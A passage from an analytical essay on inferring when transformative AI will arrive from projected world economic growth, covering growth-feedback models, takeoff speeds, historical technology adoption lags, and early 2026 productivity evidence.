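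Karnofsky thinks it is reasonable to doubt forecasts of 2036 or earlier because growth has not accelerated. The strength of this evidence depends on the event being forecast. It is decisive if the event requires AI to have already raised growth, but weak if the event is the arrival of a capability that might take decades to affect output.

Cotra's definition is the best choice for the conversion because it dates a system rather than an economic statistic and keeps a definite connection to growth, which general capability definitions and the point of no return both lack. It has two drawbacks. Forecasters must estimate the real lags that the definition excludes, and nobody can directly observe what would happen if a new system were already in use wherever it was profitable.

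## Checking whether AI must come first

The conversion works only if AI causes the growth. Written out in full, the argument for an AI date is:

1. GWP growth will pass 30% a year by some date T.
2. Only transformative AI could make GWP grow that fast.
3. Causes come before their effects.
4. So transformative AI will arrive before T.

The logic is sound, but T is unreliable because it depends heavily on the projection's starting growth rate. The causal claim has one small exception, which is that spending on data centres can raise growth before the AI they are meant for exists. But raising growth from 3% to 30% this way would take extra spending equal to about a quarter of world output in a single year, so the exception hardly matters.

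That leaves the claim that only AI could cause a growth explosion. To judge it, we need some idea of why growth accelerated in the past and why it stopped accelerating.

### The feedback loop that broke around 1880

Davidson explains that in idea-based models of long-run growth, new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people reinvest part of what they produce. Labour was accumulable too when food was scarce, because a bigger harvest allowed the population to grow.

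Davidson works through a simple model by the economist Marvin Frankel that shows why this makes such a difference:

Y = A₀ × K^(α+η) × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A₀ is a constant. The exponent α measures what capital contributes directly, and η measures how much technology improves as capital accumulates. If both were one third, doubling capital while labour stayed fixed would raise output by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. Because output rises by less than capital, each round of reinvestment adds proportionally less, and growth fades unless something other than reinvestment sustains it. If labour doubles along with capital, output rises by a factor of 2^(4/3), or about 2.5, so each round adds proportionally more and growth accelerates.

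From about 1880, people in developed countries had fewer children as they got richer, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output then raised incomes instead of population, and growth in frontier income per person stopped accelerating soon afterwards.

The population and the number of researchers kept growing after 1880. This is consistent with the theory because ideas have also been getting harder to find. Over the last 80 years, exponential growth in the number of researchers has produced only a constant growth rate in income per person. For growth to accelerate, the number of researchers would have to grow at an increasing rate, as it could when higher output led to a larger population.

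The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for the loop by comparing five isolated regions. Davidson reports that their technology levels in 1500 ranked in exactly the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. If the rankings were unrelated, a perfect match would have a 1 in 120 chance. However, Eurasia also started with better plants and animals for farming than Australia, so population may not be the explanation. Most papers on very long-run growth instead describe a structural change around the industrial revolution. If they are right, another such change might come from an unexpected direction. Growth may also have stopped accelerating because research became less productive, regardless of what happened to birth rates. Davidson looked into this and doubts it. He thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth in income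 per person.

AI could restore the loop by doing people's work. In Davidson's extreme example, a company announces robots that can do any human job for less money. Total labour then includes robots as well as humans, and the economy can use extra output to build more robots. Less complete automation might be enough. In Frankel's equation, machines that take over human tasks raise α. With η at one third, growth starts to accelerate once α passes two thirds, when human labour still contributes almost a third. Other models require more automation. In one by Philippe Aghion and two colleagues, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, so automation has to keep spreading.

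### Other ways to restart the loop

Davidson lists these alternatives to AI: whole-brain emulation, artificial wombs, genetic engineering, and everyone trying to have as many children as they biologically can. Human cloning is another. All of these except brain emulation work by producing children, who take a long time to become researchers. A child born in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052, so even an enormous baby boom starting next year would do little for growth by mid-century.

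It could do more by the 2070s, but 30% growth would still be very hard to reach. If people start work at 20, a workforce growing by 30% a year requires about 190 people for every worker, nearly all of them children. A workforce growing by 10% a year requires about six children per worker. That is at least imaginable, but capital and technology would then have to supply the other 20 percentage points of growth.

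It could take even longer for food supply to limit population again. World output per person in 2019 was about 24 times the subsistence income in Roodman's data. If population outgrew output by 2% a year, output per person would take about 160 years to fall to subsistence.

Brain emulation is a more serious candidate, and the economist Robin Hanson argues for it in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). Researchers would scan a human brain in enough detail to record the parts of every neuron, work out how each type of part turns inputs into outputs, and run the result on a computer. The first machine might cost many billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost thousands or less, so the economy could again turn output into workers. Hanson expected the computers and scanners to be ready within a few decades, but thought the models of neuron parts might take longer.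 The largest simulation he mentions had 8 million neurons, about a ten-thousandth as many as a human brain has.

Since 2008, AI trained on data has advanced much further than brain emulation, so emulation probably won't come first. Even if it did, it might not be an exception to the claim that only AI could cause a growth explosion, because an emulated brain is software and could meet Cotra's definition of transformative AI. That defense depends largely on the definition, though, and a forecaster who wants to know when systems like today's will become transformative would still get the wrong answer.

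### Faster growth without the loop

Kokotajlo considers whether space mining, fusion power or 3D printing could speed up the world economy, and thinks this is unlikely within about twenty years. He doesn't argue the point at length, but Hanson's essay in IEEE Spectrum gives a good reason to agree. In rich countries, energy, mining, transport and construction each make up only a small percentage of the economy, and manufacturing makes up less than 10% of the US economy.

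If a breakthrough made the products of a sector with 5% of output free, the people and machines it employed could do something else, and total output would rise by about 5%, once. To grow by 30% a year, an economy would need about five breakthroughs of this size every year. This estimate is too pessimistic if cheap energy leads to whole new industries, but it shows how far a single sector is from being enough. Replacing human labour would affect much more of the economy, because wages take about two thirds of all income in rich countries, and Hanson argues that much of the rest is an indirect payment for labour.

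The economy could also technically reach the milestone by recovering from a disaster. If a war cut GWP by a quarter and the economy recovered within a year, growth in the recovery year would be 33%. Forecasters can avoid this problem by counting only growth that takes output above its previous peak.

There may also be causes that nobody has thought of. Economists still disagree about why the industrial revolution happened, so it would be odd to feel certain about what could cause the next one. But for this century, the claim that only AI could cause explosive growth seems mostly right. Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%, which he gets by combining a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that growth then explodes. He makes no separate allowance for other causes, and without such AI he leans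 towards growth slowing down. (This support comes at a price: if only AI can restart the loop, a curve that assumes the loop is already running is a poor source for T.)

### Four possible orders of events

If growth does explode, transformative AI could come before the explosion, but it doesn't have to. Something else could come first, partial automation could raise growth before transformative AI exists, or growth could pay for the computing power that produces AI.

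When AI comes first, it arrives no later than the growth milestone, and subtracting the two lags from the milestone's date gives the capability date. If there is a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2075, and a 90% chance that AI would be the cause, then the probability of transformative AI by 2075 is at least 45%. It could be much higher, because AI might arrive without causing explosive growth.

Even in this case, Kokotajlo objects to predicting AI from GWP, which he compares to predicting fossil fuel consumption by extrapolating global temperatures. Temperature depends on fuel use, but power stations and cars are a better basis for forecasting fuel use. In one of his scenarios, AI takes years to spread through the economy, and much better AI exists by the time it has spread. Growth then goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. All the milestones fall close together, so it no longer matters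 which one is chosen, but Roodman's curve also gives the wrong distances between them.

If something other than AI sets off the growth explosion, the explosion's date is no guide to when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI would probably follow fairly soon, since an economy that doubles in under three years can spend far more on research. But because it would arrive after the explosion, a forecaster who subtracted the lags from the explosion date would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

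### Partial automation and slow takeoff

AI could also raise growth before any system is good enough to count as transformative. The best-known version of this idea is Christiano's slow takeoff. His definition, which AI Impacts quotes, requires GWP to complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Even the "slow" four-year doubling takes growth of about 19% a year.

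Roodman's curve easily meets this definition. When GWP doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so each doubling takes about 0.68 times as long as the one before. After a four-year doubling, the next ones take 2.7, 1.9, 1.3 and 0.9 years. The table shows when doublings of different lengths start and end, first for Roodman's explosion year of 2047 and then for 2072. The formula gives 2072 when growth starts at 3.5% in 2020.

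| Length of doubling | Years before explosion | Explosion in 2047 | Explosion in 2072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 25.2 to 17.2 | 2021–2029 | 2046–2054 |
| 4 years | 12.6 to 8.6 | 2034–2038 | 2059–2063 |
| 2 years | 6.3 to 4.3 | 2040–2042 | 2065–2067 |
| 1 year | 3.2 to 2.2 | 2043–2044 | 2068–2069 |

The four-year doubling ends more than five years before the one-year doubling starts. Any curve of this type meets the definition if B is 2 or less. At exactly 2, each doubling takes a quarter as long as the last, so a one-year doubling immediately follows a four-year one. Roodman's values of B, from 0.43 to 0.63, are well below 2. The table also shows that the world is already far from the 2047 curve, on which an eight-year doubling, with growth averaging 9% a year, began in late 2021.

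The curve is smooth by construction, so none of this is evidence that takeoff will be slow. Hanson's IEEE Spectrum essay describes much the same history as eras of steady growth separated by sudden jumps. Output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and now doubles about every 15. He calculates that if the next jump resembled the industrial revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. That leaves little time for a complete four-year doubling beforehand.

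The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects more directly that AI could improve gradually for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect GWP much, and then dominate the economy quite suddenly. A reply to the post tests this with a simple model in which AI output just adds to human output.

If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output equals human output. During that year, AI output goes from 1 to 3 while human output stays at 1, so the total goes from 2 to 4. Four years before the doubling starts, AI output is only 1/81 of human output, so the total is barely above 1. The total therefore almost doubles over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling, so takeoff just meets the definition of slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year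 doubling starts when AI output is half of human output. The total has then grown by only about half in the previous four years, plus a little ordinary growth, so takeoff is fast.

The person replying put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40–50%, up from 30%. He expected the real economy to be slower than this model because AI and humans make each other more productive and computers take time to build, but he thought that using AI mainly to improve AI could speed it up. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about a third. So even the main advocate of slow takeoff isn't confident that GWP will give years of warning.

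If partial automation does come first, an early milestone gives only a rough date for transformative AI. During a four-year doubling, growth is about six times the recent rate, which falls short of the tenfold increase in Cotra's definition, so AI that meets the definition might not exist yet. Growth of 30% is a safer milestone. AI that has raised growth that far meets her definition, so transformative AI must have arrived by then. AI that can do every human job could arrive later, since growth might reach 30% while people are still doing some jobs.

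The order of events also determines how much forecasters can learn from slow growth today. People have told Kokotajlo that anyone who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 must also see close to a 50% chance of 8% growth by 2025. Growth in 2025 was 3.5%. Anyone who accepted that reasoning should now be much more doubtful about 2032, but someone who expects AI to arrive long before growth speeds up has little reason to change their mind.

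### Growth that pays for AI

Growth can also help cause AI. The presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* treats AI capability as depending on effective compute, which is the amount of training computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better AI automates more tasks and has more economic impact, which attracts more investment to pay for better AI. In principle, growth from any other source could also provide the money.

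Ordinary growth increases AI training budgets very slowly, though. If training spending stays at a fixed share of GWP and GWP grows by 3% a year, the budget takes 78 years to increase tenfold. Raising the share from 0.1% to 1% would also increase it tenfold, and could happen within a few years. The share can't rise forever, and *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* suggests that investment will become harder to increase once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. At that point, the size of the economy would matter more.

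Accelerating growth would help much more. GWP increases about fiftyfold on the path that starts at 3.5% growth in 2020 and reaches 30% in the 2060s. But with the old loop broken, something else has to cause that acceleration. If the cause is partial automation, growth and AI progress speed each other up, and the milestone is a rough date for transformative AI. If the cause is unrelated to AI, the milestone doesn't indicate when transformative AI would arrive. It would arrive once GWP was large enough to pay for it, which could be before or after growth reached 30%.

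## Estimating the delay from capability to wide use

Even if AI does cause the growth explosion, a forecaster still has to estimate the deployment lag from the record of earlier technologies and from how AI differs from them. Average lags in that record range from two years to more than a century. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers count as the start and end of the process, rather than from how eagerly people took up each technology.

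### What fills the lag

Price is the most obvious obstacle, because few firms will pay more for a system than for the person it replaces. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expects AI to do most tasks more cheaply than people as soon as it can do them at all, because renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour at the time. But he allows that the first system able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, and that demand for chips could push prices back up once AI was adding trillions of dollars to the economy.

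A cheap system may still make too many mistakes. If a job has 20 steps and the system gets each one right 98% of the time, it finishes the job without an error only about two times in three. Somebody then has to check all its work, which uses up part of the saving.

Wide use also requires enough chips to run many copies. Davidson points out that if AI could do half of all cognitive tasks but the world had only enough computing power to run one such system, it would replace hardly anybody. By his figures, matching one brain takes about ten of Nvidia's A100 chips, so running ten million AI workers at once would take 100 million chips. Newer chips are faster and AI can work all night, but building that much capacity could still take years.

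Physical work also needs robots, vehicles and factories. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if machinery and technology stay fixed. But an economy growing by 30% a year takes more than five years to quadruple, so in this model a shortage of equipment would do more to limit how long explosive growth lasted than to stop it from reaching 30%.

Firms also have to reorganise. Davidson says AI can "readily" perform a task only if the necessary engineering and changes to workflows would be profitable, and if organisations that made them a priority could finish within a year. A firm with other priorities would take longer. In fields such as medicine, regulators may have to approve the system first.

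Finally, the developer may not release the system. In 2026, developers paused work on some of their most capable models and let only selected customers use others. A pause in training delays the capability date, whereas a restricted release lengthens the deployment lag.

### Electric motors in American factories

Economists who write about slow adoption usually start with the electrification of factories. According to Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. By 1889, motors in American manufacturing had a capacity of just over 15,000 horsepower, about 0.3% of the power driving machines. David (1990) puts their share at less than 5% in 1899. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put it at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in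 1929. So motors took about 36 years to go from first use to half of factory power, and the rise from under 5% to half took the last 20.

These percentages measure the share of power that came from electric motors, but they don't show whether a factory had changed how it worked. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. The whole system turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. Early adopters replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later, manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. Eventually they put a separate motor on each machine, which let them build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order the work required. Some older plants still had a motor turning the original shafts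 in the 1960s.

David and Wright attribute the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s mainly to the cost of replacing factories that still worked. Another reason was that electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after 1914–17, when large central stations were replacing factories' own generators. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which covers North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, also attributes delays to the time it took to improve electricity transmission and financial markets. AI has equivalents of all these obstacles, although a firm can usually change its software more easily than its building.

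### When steam became good enough

Steam spread even more slowly. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam provided no more power than water in Britain until 1830, according to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). By 1870, steam provided about 90% of the power from steam, water and wind combined. Even then, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farms and most services used hardly any.

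Crafts also estimated how much steam engines and railways added to the growth of British output per worker. The contribution was 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year before 1830 and peaked at 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870. He concludes that steam had its main effect about 80 years after Watt's engine, while electricity in the United States took about 40 years from the first commercial power stations. In the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), he puts steam's peak at about a hundred years after Watt's engine.

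The 80-year figure would be a poor estimate of the deployment lag for two reasons. It includes the time until steam affected productivity, so subtracting the output lag separately would count that lag twice. It also starts when the steam engine was not yet worth buying for most purposes. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 in 1870. High-pressure engines, which burned much less coal, became economical for these mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s.

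This matters for Cotra's definition, which depends on what a system would do if people used it wherever it was profitable. By a similar test, Watt's engine of 1769 would not have counted as transformative, and the decades engineers spent making steam cheap would come before the capability date, not after it. Similarly, electric motors in 1891 were usually cheaper than steam engines only for small amounts of power. Counting from when utilities cut their prices in 1914–17, electric motors took 12 to 15 years to reach nearly 80% of factory power, rather than 46.

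Measuring adoption from such a late date probably makes it look too fast, because many factories had already switched by then. Technologies become profitable for different users at different times, so there is no single starting date. Still, most of the famous delays include a long period of improvement that Cotra's definition excludes. The longer figures are more appropriate for dating the first human-level AI regardless of its cost.

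### Lags across many countries

Two case studies are a small sample. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) used data from 1820 to 2003 to estimate lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption was 47 years, and the median was 35. In the version they published in 2010, the average was 45 years.

Comin and Hobijn inferred the year in which each country started using each technology from how its use grew over time. In their model, use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a country where use is still rising steeply must have started recently. For steam and motor ships, this method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. But the method often fails, and they discarded almost a third of their 1,278 estimates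 because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

The adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, not when most people or firms use it. A country can adopt a technology early and still use it very little, so *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separately estimates when countries adopted each of 25 technologies and how intensively they used them, across 139 countries.

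Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work in 2026 to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. Their average lag is 41 years, but it varies enormously:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
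| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Newer technologies generally spread faster, but electric cars and solar power are exceptions. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype and solar power from a silicon cell made at Bell Labs. Both inventions worked, but neither was cheap enough for most buyers until decades later. The table lists the same year of invention for personal computers and electric cars, but the lag is 23 years longer for electric cars.

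The two-year lag for 4G has the opposite problem, because it is based on the number of people who live within reach of a 4G network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. By this measure, developing countries' intensity of use is 135% of rich countries', compared with 53% for all technologies together.

Fink and colleagues also estimated how the lag changes with the year of invention. Their equation for technologies invented before 1990, which excludes the mobile networks measured by coverage, implies a typical lag of about ten and a half years for something invented in 2026. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, and the trend is based on few technologies. But ten years is a much better starting point than the 41-year average, which gives spinning machines and steamships the same weight as computers.

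This estimate is too short for the conversion if AI has to be in wide use before growth takes off, because it covers only the time until a technology arrives. But it could be too long because it describes the average country, while a few large economies produce most of the world's output. Comin and Hobijn found that the United States and Britain adopted new technologies much faster than the rest of the world.

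### Having access to AI and working differently

AI is easier to try than any of the technologies in the table. Anybody with a phone can open a chatbot, sometimes within minutes of its release. Counts of AI users are therefore a bad guide to the deployment lag, because somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as an accountant whose firm has rebuilt its bookkeeping around AI.

Surveys of firms have a similar weakness. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, but it now asks whether they use it in any business function. A firm that has only used AI to draft advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The reported share of firms using AI can therefore rise between the two versions without any firm changing what it does, so the two sets of answers don't form a single trend.

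Questions about whether large firms are scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) come closer to the right measure. But a company can say yes after introducing agents in only one department. Electrification had the same ambiguity, since a factory that used one big electric motor to turn its old shafts counted as using electricity, as did a factory designed around electric power.

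The most important figure for the conversion is the share of the economy's work that AI does, which is comparable to the share of factory power that came from electric motors. If half of all firms use AI for 2% of their work, AI does about 1% of the work overall. Its deployment has barely begun, even though a survey could correctly find that half of firms use it.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They don't deny that it could be transformative, but Narayanan says in a presentation of the argument that these effects will unfold over decades.

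Their main reason is that researchers can improve a model quickly, but adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models, as Narayanan explained to O'Reilly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises the process in four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt them, and finally organisations, laws and norms adapt. Progress at each stage depends on the stages before it, and experience with real users feeds back into research.

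The essay contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Kokotajlo in which a relatively isolated research laboratory develops superintelligent AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, such a laboratory would lack much of the experience it needed. oliviahelens, who criticises their position in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, still accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields and that human organisations constrain it.

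The history of electricity gives one reason to expect a delay between capability and wide use. Replacing a steam engine with a motor was fairly easy, but factories needed a new layout to get the full benefit, and managers took decades to work out and pay for one. If AI mostly helps people with parts of their existing jobs, a similar delay could follow. Employees might write reports faster, for example, but still wait two weeks for a manager to approve them.

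### AI that speeds up its own adoption

Sufficiently capable AI might spread faster than electric motors did because it could redesign the firms that adopt it. Engineers had to plan each electrified factory separately, but AI could write the software that connects it to a firm's systems, work out which tasks to combine, train the staff and answer their questions. Once one AI worker had learned a job, its owner could copy it as many times as the available chips allowed.

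A firm might not need to reorganise much to use Cotra's virtual worker. It could give the worker an account, a manager and a list of tasks, as it would a new remote employee. The comparison with a motor turning old shafts is weaker here, because the motor only changed the source of the factory's power, while the virtual worker adds labour, which is useful even if the office runs as before.

This does not reduce the lag to zero. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, regulators can refuse permission, and some customers will insist on dealing with a person. AI could help with the engineering and paperwork, but working faster would not make a cautious hospital trust it. The owners of a very capable system might also have stronger reasons to restrict it than the owners of a weak one.

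Still, the reply seems right about systems close to Cotra's definition. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for AI that needs people to arrange work around it. Much of their disagreement with people who expect rapid adoption may therefore be about which systems will exist, not how quickly firms would use a given system.

### The lag depends on how capable the system is

If more capable AI spreads faster, AI has no single deployment lag. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* helps show why by distinguishing capabilities takeoff, in which AI systems improve as they approach and pass human intelligence, from impact takeoff, in which AI's effect on the world goes from significant to transformative. Either can be faster than the other.

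Suppose, for example, that AI able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks exists in 2035, and AI able to do all of them exists in 2045. The table shows what happens if both systems have the same deployment lag, and what happens if the more capable one spreads faster.

| | AI that does a fifth of tasks | AI that does all tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability date | 2035 | 2045 | 10 years |
| Wide use, with a 20-year lag for both | 2055 | 2065 | 10 years |
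| Wide use, with lags of 20 and 10 years | 2055 | 2055 | None |

In the last row, ten years of steady technical progress affect the economy all at once. If the lag for the more capable system were only five years, it would be in wide use by 2050, before the weaker system had finished spreading, and firms would probably skip the weaker one. Regulation can have the reverse effect. If both systems appeared within a year of each other but governments lifted restrictions on them gradually over several decades, a fast capabilities takeoff would be followed by a slow impact takeoff.

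Davidson considers impact takeoff more important but harder to forecast, and his measures of impact leave out some possible delays. His model is therefore more useful for estimating the time between capability levels than for estimating the deployment lag.

A forecaster has to choose a level of capability before choosing a lag. Using the adoption lag of today's chatbots to date the arrival of human-level AI would mix two different systems. If the date of the growth milestone is fixed, a forecaster who expects AI to spread faster should infer that it will arrive later. For example, if growth reaches 30% in 2066 and the output lag is zero, a deployment lag of 20 years puts the capability date in 2046, while a lag of five years puts it in 2061.

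That inference is valid only if the milestone date is fixed. Most people who expect rapid adoption also expect growth to accelerate sooner, but Roodman's curve cannot account for their view of adoption, so they would have to change the milestone date for reasons unrelated to the curve.

For a system that meets Cotra's definition, a deployment lag of about ten years seems a reasonable central estimate, with a range from two to 25. Two years would allow roughly a year to change workflows and another to add chips, if firms and governments prioritised adoption. Twenty-five years is a little longer than electric motors took to go from under 5% to half of factory power. A lag of 20 years or more is a better guess for AI that can do only a fifth of cognitive tasks and needs people to reorganise their work around it.

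## Estimating the delay from wide use to measured output

The output lag starts when AI is in wide use and ends when growth reaches the milestone, so its length depends heavily on what counts as wide use. If wide use means that most office workers have a chatbot, the lag could last for decades. If it means that AI does a large share of the economy's work, much of the reorganising and building will already have happened, and the rest might take only a few years.

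The delay from wide use to measured output depends on what counts as wide use. David and Wright found that productivity in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s. That was about 40 years after an electric motor first drove factory machinery, but only a few years after motors supplied half of factory power. The ten-year deployment lag for AI uses the stricter meaning of wide use, because it includes time for firms to change their workflows. A forecaster who adds a long output lag for the same changes counts them twice.

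### Investment that the accounts miss

Companies that adopt a new technology also have to redesign jobs, write software and train staff. This work is an investment because it raises later output, but national accounts record much of it as an ordinary cost. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official figures therefore understate productivity growth while companies are making these investments and overstate it when the investments later raise output.

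Suppose a company has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to a project to reorganise production around AI, and output falls to 90. Output per employee appears to have dropped by 10%, although the ten people on the project are making something valuable. When the project ends, they go back to production, and the new process lets everybody make 20% more. Output rises from 90 to 120, which looks like a 33% improvement.

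Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, after counting hidden investment related to computers and software, US total factor productivity (the output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain) was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. Their 2018 working paper gives a gap of 11.3% at the end of 2004. The increase over those 13 years implies that official statistics understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. That is a large correction for economists trying to explain slow productivity growth, but it is too small to hide growth of 30%, or even 6%.

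The effect could be larger for AI. If companies everywhere gradually moved a tenth of their staff to reorganisation projects over five years, measured growth would be about two percentage points lower in each of those years. That would cancel most of the world's normal growth, but the effect would end when companies stopped adding people to the projects.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Work that AI can't do is a more lasting obstacle. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy in which output requires many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, just as free architectural drawings don't reduce the number of bricks a house needs. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve, however fast the others get better.

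Suppose AI can do tasks that make up half the cost of a product, and it does them for a hundredth of the old price. A product that used to cost $100 now costs $50.50. Another hundredfold improvement in the AI would save only about 50 cents more. The second improvement would hardly affect output, even though AI researchers could reasonably describe it as just as impressive as the first.

The limit weakens if customers can switch to products that need less human work, or if AI learns the remaining tasks. The limit also makes the last tasks unusually important. When people do 10% of the original work and AI does the rest almost for free, automating half of the remaining human work can double output.

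### Turning cost savings into growth

We can use the same reasoning to estimate how much AI adds to measured growth. Suppose AI comes to do tasks that account for 20% of all costs, and does them for 30% less. Total costs fall by 6%, so the same resources can produce 6.4% more (1/0.94 = 1.064). If this happens over ten years, it adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

The table repeats this calculation for larger savings, on the assumption that every product needs the same mix of tasks as before and that the people and machines AI replaces are put to other work.

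| Share of costs affected | Saving on those costs | Total gain in output | Added growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 6.4% | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 2.9 points |
| 80% | 80% | 178% | 10.8 points |
| 95% | 95% | 926% | 26.2 points |

Only the last row raises world economic growth from 3% to about 30%. Even the first row is more than three times Acemoglu's forecast of less than 2% extra output over ten years, but it would be hard to notice in world growth figures. The IMF's figure for 2025 changed by half that much between October 2025 and October 2026.

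The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the savings in the 80% row arrived over four years instead of ten, they would add about 29 points to annual growth, enough to pass the milestone for at least those four years. A slower rollout of the same AI would never reach it. A longer delay can therefore lower peak growth as well as postpone it, and subtracting a fixed number of years from the milestone date doesn't account for this.

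### Physical capital and free goods

Some of the gain takes longer to arrive because firms need time to build. When output rises, people can afford to invest in more machines and buildings, which raise output again. If capital earns a third of all income, the 6.4% gain in the example eventually becomes about 9.7%, so about a third of the total arrives only after the new capital is built. Getting permission to build can also take time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

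Other benefits may never appear in output. GDP generally values goods at what buyers pay, so a free chatbot adds little directly, however useful it is. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Brynjolfsson and another group of researchers ran online experiments to measure how much people would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. They estimated that the benefits to users are worth substantially more than the chatbot companies' revenues.

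If AI's benefits reach GDP five years late, a forecaster can correct for the delay by subtracting five years from the projected explosion date. But if AI mostly makes valuable things free, life could change enormously without growth ever reaching 30%, and subtracting years would not correct for that.

### What the 2026 evidence shows

Software is a good place to look for early effects, because AI companies measure how much their own programmers produce. In the figures Cunningham and colleagues collected, the gains are smaller when the measure is closer to useful output. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a company survey, its staff reported roughly a fourfold gain in productivity. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

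None of these numbers comes from a controlled experiment, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. In an experiment with tools from early 2025, AI made experienced programmers less productive. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people's reports of their own productivity are still weak evidence.

Even accurate counts of code would exaggerate the effect on output. If programmers spent a third of their time writing code and AI made that part eight times as fast, they could finish only about 1.4 times as many projects, because deciding what to build, checking it and talking to customers would take as long as before. The effect on output would also depend on whether anyone wanted the extra software.

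Managers outside the AI industry report much less. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed over 5,000 executives. About nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point of productivity growth a year. Executives may miss small effects, but they would probably notice if AI were doing half of the work.

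There is more disagreement about the whole US economy. Fortune (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson estimates productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade, and argues that the hidden investments are now raising productivity. His estimate partly reflects a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. That revision removed only about a quarter of a percent of American employment, so most of the increase in productivity growth must have another source.

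The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* is more sceptical, partly because only about 13% of working-age adults use generative AI every day. The most useful check is *Tracking the economic singularity*, from Brynjolfsson's own research group, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In July 2026, it found no break from recent levels in the growth of either labour productivity or total factor productivity. One good year of productivity growth could be the start of a J-curve's upswing, but it could also have other causes.

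### Growth from building AI

Measured growth can also rise too early, because spending on AI counts as output before the AI has made anyone more productive. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that.

The world economy produces well over $100 trillion a year, so the increase in spending could add at most about a third of a percentage point to world growth in 2026. The actual contribution is probably smaller, because some of the money pays for higher prices or replaces other investment. The maximum is about half of what AI adds in the first row of the table, and it requires no productivity gain. Anyone looking for early effects of AI in GWP should subtract this spending first.

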